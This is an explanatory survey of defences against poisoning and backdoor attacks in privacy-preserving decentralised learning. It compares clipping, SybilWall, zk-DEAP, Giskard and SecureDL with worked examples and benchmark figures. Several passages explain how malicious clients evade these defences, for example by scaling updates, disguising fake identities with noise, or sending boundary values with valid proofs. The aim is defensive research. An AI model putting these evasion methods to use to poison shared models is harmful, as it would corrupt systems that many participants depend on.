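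## Can clients reject harmful updates that they cannot see?

Masks hide harmful updates as well as honest ones. In a poisoning attack, a client alters its update to ruin its neighbours' models or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears in the input. Clients usually defend themselves by comparing the updates they receive and discounting those that look wrong, but a client that receives only a masked sum has nothing to compare. (Papers on the subject call clients that send bad updates Byzantine, a term that also covers faulty ones.)

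### One bad update among six

Suppose a receiver holds the value 22 for some parameter, and its six neighbours hold 12, 30, 25, 40, 8 and 20. Honest values always lie between 0 and 100, and arithmetic wraps at 1,000. The receiver gets the masked sum, 135, adds its own value and divides by seven to get an average of 22.4. If the last neighbour multiplies its 20 by ten, the receiver gets 315, and its average rises to 48.1. It can't tell that anything is wrong, because six honest values can add up to as much as 600. If the neighbour sent 800, the sum would be 915, so the receiver would know that somebody had cheated, but not who.

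If a server averaged 1,000 updates, the same change would move the result by 0.18 instead of 25.7. Masks prevent the exact form of the state-override attack, because the attacker must know the other neighbours' updates, but an attacker can do damage without that precision. In *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness*, Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained ten clients that averaged everything they received. When two of the ten scaled up their models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84 to 13 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

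### Defences that read every update

Self-centred clipping, which Pasquini and colleagues tested against their echo attack, comes from He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*. Each client i calculates

new xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ)),

where j runs over the client and its neighbours, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of client j in the average, and clip shortens any difference longer than τ to the length τ. With τ = 10, the receiver in the example changes the six differences from −10, 8, 3, 18, −14 and 178 to −10, 8, 3, 10, −10 and 10. Its average becomes 23.6 instead of 48.1. The bad update now has no more influence than the honest 40, although clipping has also shortened two honest differences.

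He et al. prove that averaging with clipping still brings the honest clients' models closer together if those clients are well connected and the malicious ones have little weight. Each step multiplies the average squared difference from the mean by at most (1 − γ + c√δ)². Here γ is the spectral gap of the network without its malicious clients, δ is the largest share of any honest client's average that malicious clients control, and c is a constant. If γ is smaller than c√δ, the factor exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that the models get closer.

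No other algorithm can fully make up for a poorly connected network. Suppose two large groups, A and B, have a single link between them, and one malicious client has a link to each. All clients in A hold 0. In one case B also holds 0, and the malicious client pretends to have a third group behind it that holds 1. In the other, B holds 1 and the invented group holds 0. Clients in A see one group with 0 and one with 1 in both cases, so they cannot tell whether the true average is 0, as in the first case, or 0.5, as in the second. A register of all clients would expose the invented group, but He and colleagues consider it unrealistic for general networks.

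According to *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), the results of clipping are very sensitive to τ, and the original theory's rule for setting τ requires information that real clients don't have. In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023), Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso designed attacks that succeed despite clipping. They conclude that decentralised learning is less robust than federated learning whatever the topology, and that closing the gap means sacrificing efficiency and the freedom to choose links.

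Clipping can also increase privacy leakage, because it ties each client's model more closely to its own data; if τ shrinks to zero, each client trains alone. This closer tie is why clipping made the echo attack of Pasquini and colleagues more effective.

SybilWall, the defence proposed in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, targets attackers that spread a poisoned model through many fake identities. It assumes that these identities send similar models, because they share the same altered training data. Each round of SybilWall has four steps:

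1. Each client adds its new model to the sum of all its earlier ones and signs the result, which is its model history. It sends this history to its neighbours, who recover the new model by subtracting the previous history.
2. It also forwards to each neighbour one history that it has received from somebody else. It chooses this history at random but favours clients nearby, so that a client with only one fake neighbour can still compare it with another fake client further away.
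3. It calculates the cosine similarity between every two histories it holds. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. It averages its neighbours' models, giving little weight to any whose history closely resembles another. Its own model always gets the greatest weight.

The tests of SybilWall used 99 honest clients with at most eight neighbours each, four image datasets and uneven data. When each honest client had four links to fake clients on average, most other defences failed, including the median and Krum (which keeps only the model closest to its nearest neighbours), while SybilWall was hardly affected. With one such link per honest client, SybilWall stopped attackers from swapping two labels, but backdoor attacks slowly became more successful throughout training. SybilWall looks for similar models, so adding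 fake identities made both attacks less successful, but it can't stop a single attacker that uses one identity. An attacker could also disguise its identities by adding noise to parameters that have little effect, or by training a separate model for each identity if it has enough computing power.

Neither clipping nor SybilWall works on masked inputs as it stands. Clipping needs the distance between the receiver's model and each neighbour's, which the receiver can't compute from a sum. The receiver also can't clip a masked message, because the masks would no longer cancel, and it can't rely on a malicious sender to clip its own update. SybilWall compares models, but two masked messages look unrelated even if the models beneath them are identical. SybilWall also shows a client's model history to clients that aren't its neighbours, and anyone who receives two consecutive histories can subtract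 one from the other to get the client's update.

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

The sender can instead prove that its hidden value is acceptable. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) does this without a server by combining three cryptographic tools. Additively homomorphic encryption, which P4L also uses, makes it possible to add the hidden values. Threshold decryption splits the key among several holders, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that each value obeys a rule.

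The encryption uses the same arithmetic as the Diffie-Hellman example, with the numbers 2 and 11. Suppose the secret key is 3, so the public key is 2³ = 8. To encrypt a value s, a client picks a random number r and publishes the pair (2ʳ, 2ˢ × 8ʳ), taking the remainder of each number after division by 11.

- **Encrypting.** Client 1 has the value 2 and picks r = 7, which gives (7, 8). Client 2 has the value 3 and picks r = 4, which gives (5, 10).
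- **Adding.** Anyone can multiply the pairs entry by entry, which gives (35, 80), or (2, 3) after taking remainders. This pair is an encryption of 2 + 3.
- **Splitting the key.** Nobody holds the key 3. The clients hold points on the line 3 + 4x, so client 1 has 7, client 2 has 11 and client 3 has 15, and any two of them can decrypt.
- **Decrypting.** Clients 1 and 2 raise the first entry of the pair, 2, to their own points and publish the results, 2⁷ → 7 and 2¹¹ → 2. Anyone can then calculate 7² / 2 = 8, which is also 2³, the number that the complete key would have given. Dividing the second entry, 3, by 8 leaves 10 (because 8 × 10 = 80 leaves 3), and 10 is 2⁵, so the sum is 5.

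The last step is a search for the exponent 5, which works only because the sum is small. With 500 clients and values up to 255, the search takes at most 358 steps.

The client must also link its proof to the encrypted value. Otherwise it could prove that 34 lies between 0 and 255 and attach an encryption of 100,000. In the simplest version of zk-DEAP, the client derives part of the proof's randomness from a hash of the encrypted value, and a second proof shows that the first proof and the encrypted value contain the same number. Each client broadcasts its encrypted value with these proofs. The others check the proofs, multiply the valid encrypted values and decrypt the product, each proving that it used its piece of the key correctly.

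Ramanan and colleagues built three variants, which differ in the proof system, and measured them on one processor thread for a single number per client. The last two columns are for 100 clients:

| Proof system | Rule tested | Time to prove | Time to check one proof | Message size | Data each client sends | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | – | – | – | 47 ms |
| Bulletproofs | Value is 0 to 255 | 2.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 924 bytes | 92 KB | 165 ms |
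| zk-SNARK | Value is 0 or 1 | 79.7 ms | 9.7 ms | 1,981 bytes | 196 KB | 1,087 ms |
| zk-STARK | Value is 0 or 1 | 72.9 ms | 1.1 ms | 18,803 bytes | 1,862 KB | 233 ms |

Bulletproofs are the fastest but mainly suit range checks. zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs can express almost any rule, such as a limit on the length of a whole update. zk-SNARKs need public parameters from a set-up ceremony, which is safe as long as at least one participant destroyed its secret. zk-STARKs need no ceremony, and a quantum computer couldn't forge them, though it could break the encryption that all three variants share.

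These proofs need little computation and traffic for a vote or a sensor reading but a lot for a model. Ramanan and colleagues estimate 3.4 seconds for 1,000 parameters, but this covers only making one client's proofs and checking them once. With 100 clients, each has to check the proofs of 99 others, which takes about 116 seconds. For the 270,000 parameters of ResNet20, the same calculation gives nearly nine hours of checking and 25 GB of outgoing traffic per client in every round.

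Ramanan and colleagues expect that proving many parameters together would be much faster. They cite LZKSA, a server-based system that needs about 0.02 seconds to prove that an update from a CIFAR-10 model follows a rule and 0.006 seconds to check the proof. In 2020, GOPA already let clients prove the range of a hidden value without a trusted server, although Ramanan and colleagues call zk-DEAP the first protocol to combine privacy, checked inputs and decentralisation.

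### Who holds the key

In zk-DEAP, the clients generate the key together, and each keeps one piece. In the test with 100 clients, any 50 pieces were enough to decrypt. Honest clients use their pieces only on the sum, but every client receives every encrypted update, so any 50 colluding clients could decrypt each update separately and see as much as a server that receives unmasked updates. The privacy of the updates therefore depends on how hard it is to corrupt 50 clients.

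That protection weakens as the group gets smaller. If a receiver and its six neighbours shared a key and required a majority to decrypt, four colluders could read the other three updates. With pairwise masks, the other six members would all have to collude to read one update. Threshold keys therefore handle dropouts better than pairwise masks but protect less against collusion.

A network could also give the pieces of the key to a small fixed committee. If any three of five holders can decrypt, three who collude can read every update, and training stops if three are offline. The committee is in effect a server with five operators. Ten hospitals might accept this if they choose the holders themselves, but in an open network an attacker could fill the committee with fake identities. Ramanan and colleagues fix the list of clients when they generate the key. This keeps out later fakes but not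 those that joined earlier, so the system still needs admission control.

The key also stays in use for many rounds. If an attacker later steals enough pieces of the key, it can decrypt every update it has stored. The clients can limit this by replacing the key regularly, which takes about a minute for 100 clients.

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over many committees instead. A random seed assigns the clients to small committees arranged as a tree. Each client splits its answers into secret pieces for a committee, and the committees combine the results up the tree. They compute an approximate median instead of an average, because the median hardly depends on how extreme a bad value is.

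The committees find the median by counting. With the scaled-up update, the six neighbours' values are 12, 30, 25, 40, 8 and 200. The committees first count how many values are at most 128. Five are, which is more than half, so the median must be 128 or lower. They then repeat the count for 64, 32, 16 and so on, halving the remaining range each time, and reach 30 after eight counts. Without the attack, they would have reached 25. The attacker can't push the result any further by sending 2,000 instead of 200, because its value adds at most one to each count. Each count also includes random noise, so that the results satisfy differential privacy.

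Giskard tolerates almost a quarter of clients being malicious. In tests with up to a million clients, it cut the busiest client's traffic by nearly three orders of magnitude compared with the closest alternative. Touat and colleagues argue that a single committee doesn't scale because its members' work grows with the network.

Giskard's secret sharing requires fewer than a third of each committee's members to be malicious, and a small committee can exceed this limit by chance. If 10 per cent of all clients are malicious, a random committee of 20 exceeds it about once in 400 draws. If 25 per cent are malicious, it does so about once in five draws, so committees have to be much larger. Giskard draws its committees only once, during set-up, and its proof assumes that the attacker chose which clients to control before the draw. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker that bribes members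 of a known committee.

### Comparing updates without revealing them

SecureDL, the protocol of Ghavamipour and colleagues, lets the clients run a comparison on hidden updates themselves. Each client splits its update into random pieces that add up to it and gives one piece to every client. The clients then calculate with the pieces. For every pair of clients, they do the following:

1. They compute the cosine similarity between the receiver's update and the sender's.
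2. They compare it with a threshold and replace the sender's update with zero if it falls below.
3. They scale an accepted update to the same length as the receiver's own.

For example, a receiver whose own update is (3, 4) would accept (30, 40), because it points in the same direction, but would shrink it to (3, 4). The receiver would reject (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. It learns only the average of the accepted updates.

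Adding hidden numbers is easy, since each client adds its own pieces. Multiplying them, which the cosine requires, takes a prepared set of three random numbers, known as a Beaver triple. Suppose the clients want the product of the hidden numbers 12 and 5, and arithmetic wraps at 100. They hold pieces of the random numbers a = 45 and b = 33, and of their product, c = 85. They reveal 12 − 45, which wraps to 67, and 5 − 33, which wraps to 72. These two numbers disclose nothing, because a and b are random. The product is then

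c + 67·b + 72·a + 67·72 = 85 + 11 + 40 + 24 = 160, which wraps to 60.

The clients can calculate this on their pieces of a, b and c, so nobody sees the 60 either. Square roots and divisions take about 15 rounds of approximation built from such multiplications.

With ten clients on CIFAR-10, SecureDL did about as well as defences that read the updates:

| Attack | Malicious clients | Plain average | Median of readable updates | SecureDL |
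|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.2% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Reversed updates | 2 | 53.8% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Scaled-up updates | 2 | 13.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 2 | 16.3% | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Training on false labels | 2 | 60.3% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| All four combined | 4 | 10.2% | 80.8% | 80.1% |

The method tested by Ghavamipour and colleagues kept its accuracy on MNIST even when 80 per cent of clients were malicious, because each client judges incoming updates against its own. A median fails once most clients are malicious. But the experiment spread the data evenly across clients. When clients hold different kinds of data, honest updates can point in different directions, and a threshold strict enough to stop attackers might also exclude honest neighbours.

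On CIFAR-10, the three steps together took 0.3 seconds with three clients, 2.2 seconds with ten and 15.9 seconds with 30. Traffic grows with the cube of the number of clients, so 30 clients exchange about 27 times as much data as ten. These figures exclude the preparation of the Beaver triples, which the clients have to repeat because each triple is safe for only one multiplication.

The privacy proof covers up to n − 1 colluding clients out of n, but only if they follow the protocol. A client could pass the check and then add 500 to its piece of the final total, raising the result by 500. Ghavamipour and colleagues suggest attaching authentication codes to the pieces to detect such changes, but their protocol is secure only against honest-but-curious clients.

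### What still gets through

An attacker can do harm while obeying every rule. In the first example, if values must lie between 0 and 100, the malicious neighbour can send 100 with a valid proof, which raises the receiver's average from 22.4 to 33.9. Ramanan and colleagues acknowledge that a loose rule lets harmful inputs through. A tighter rule would also exclude some honest clients, and no rule about the values can show that a client trained on genuine data.

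SecureDL's comparison also leaves room for harmful updates. If an attacker takes an update that points in the same direction as the receiver's and adds a harmful part half as long at right angles to it, the cosine similarity is still 0.89. The false-label attack, which produces plausible updates, reduced SecureDL's accuracy by seven percentage points.

Rules that depend on the receiver's model are also hard to combine with proofs by the sender. In D-PSGD, each receiver has a different model, so a sender would have to prove that its hidden update is close to a model that the receiver also wants to hide.

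Malicious clients can also stop participating partway through a round. In SecureDL, the result needs every client's pieces, so one client that stops responding blocks the round for everyone. In zk-DEAP, a client that vanishes before sending its value is left out, and decryption succeeds as long as enough key holders remain. Giskard guarantees a result even if malicious clients send nothing or malformed pieces. Restarting a blocked round without the missing client is risky if somebody has already received the first sum, because the two sums together would expose that client's update, as in the attack with a faked dropout.

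A malicious client can also send different messages to different neighbours. Ramanan and colleagues assume that all honest clients eventually receive the same set of messages. If a malicious client sends its encrypted value to only half of them, the two halves calculate different products, and their partial decryptions can't be combined. As with dropouts, the clients would first have to agree on one list. SybilWall likewise assumes that every client sends the same model to all its neighbours.

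Neighbours that receive readable models can compare them to check that a client sent everyone the same update. They cannot do this with masked neighbourhood sums, because each neighbour receives a differently masked copy. A client could hide 20 in the copy for one neighbour and 200 in the copy for another, and the two copies would look equally random. To prevent this, each client could publish one commitment to its update and prove that every masked copy contains the committed value. CESAR and the other neighbourhood schemes include no such proof.
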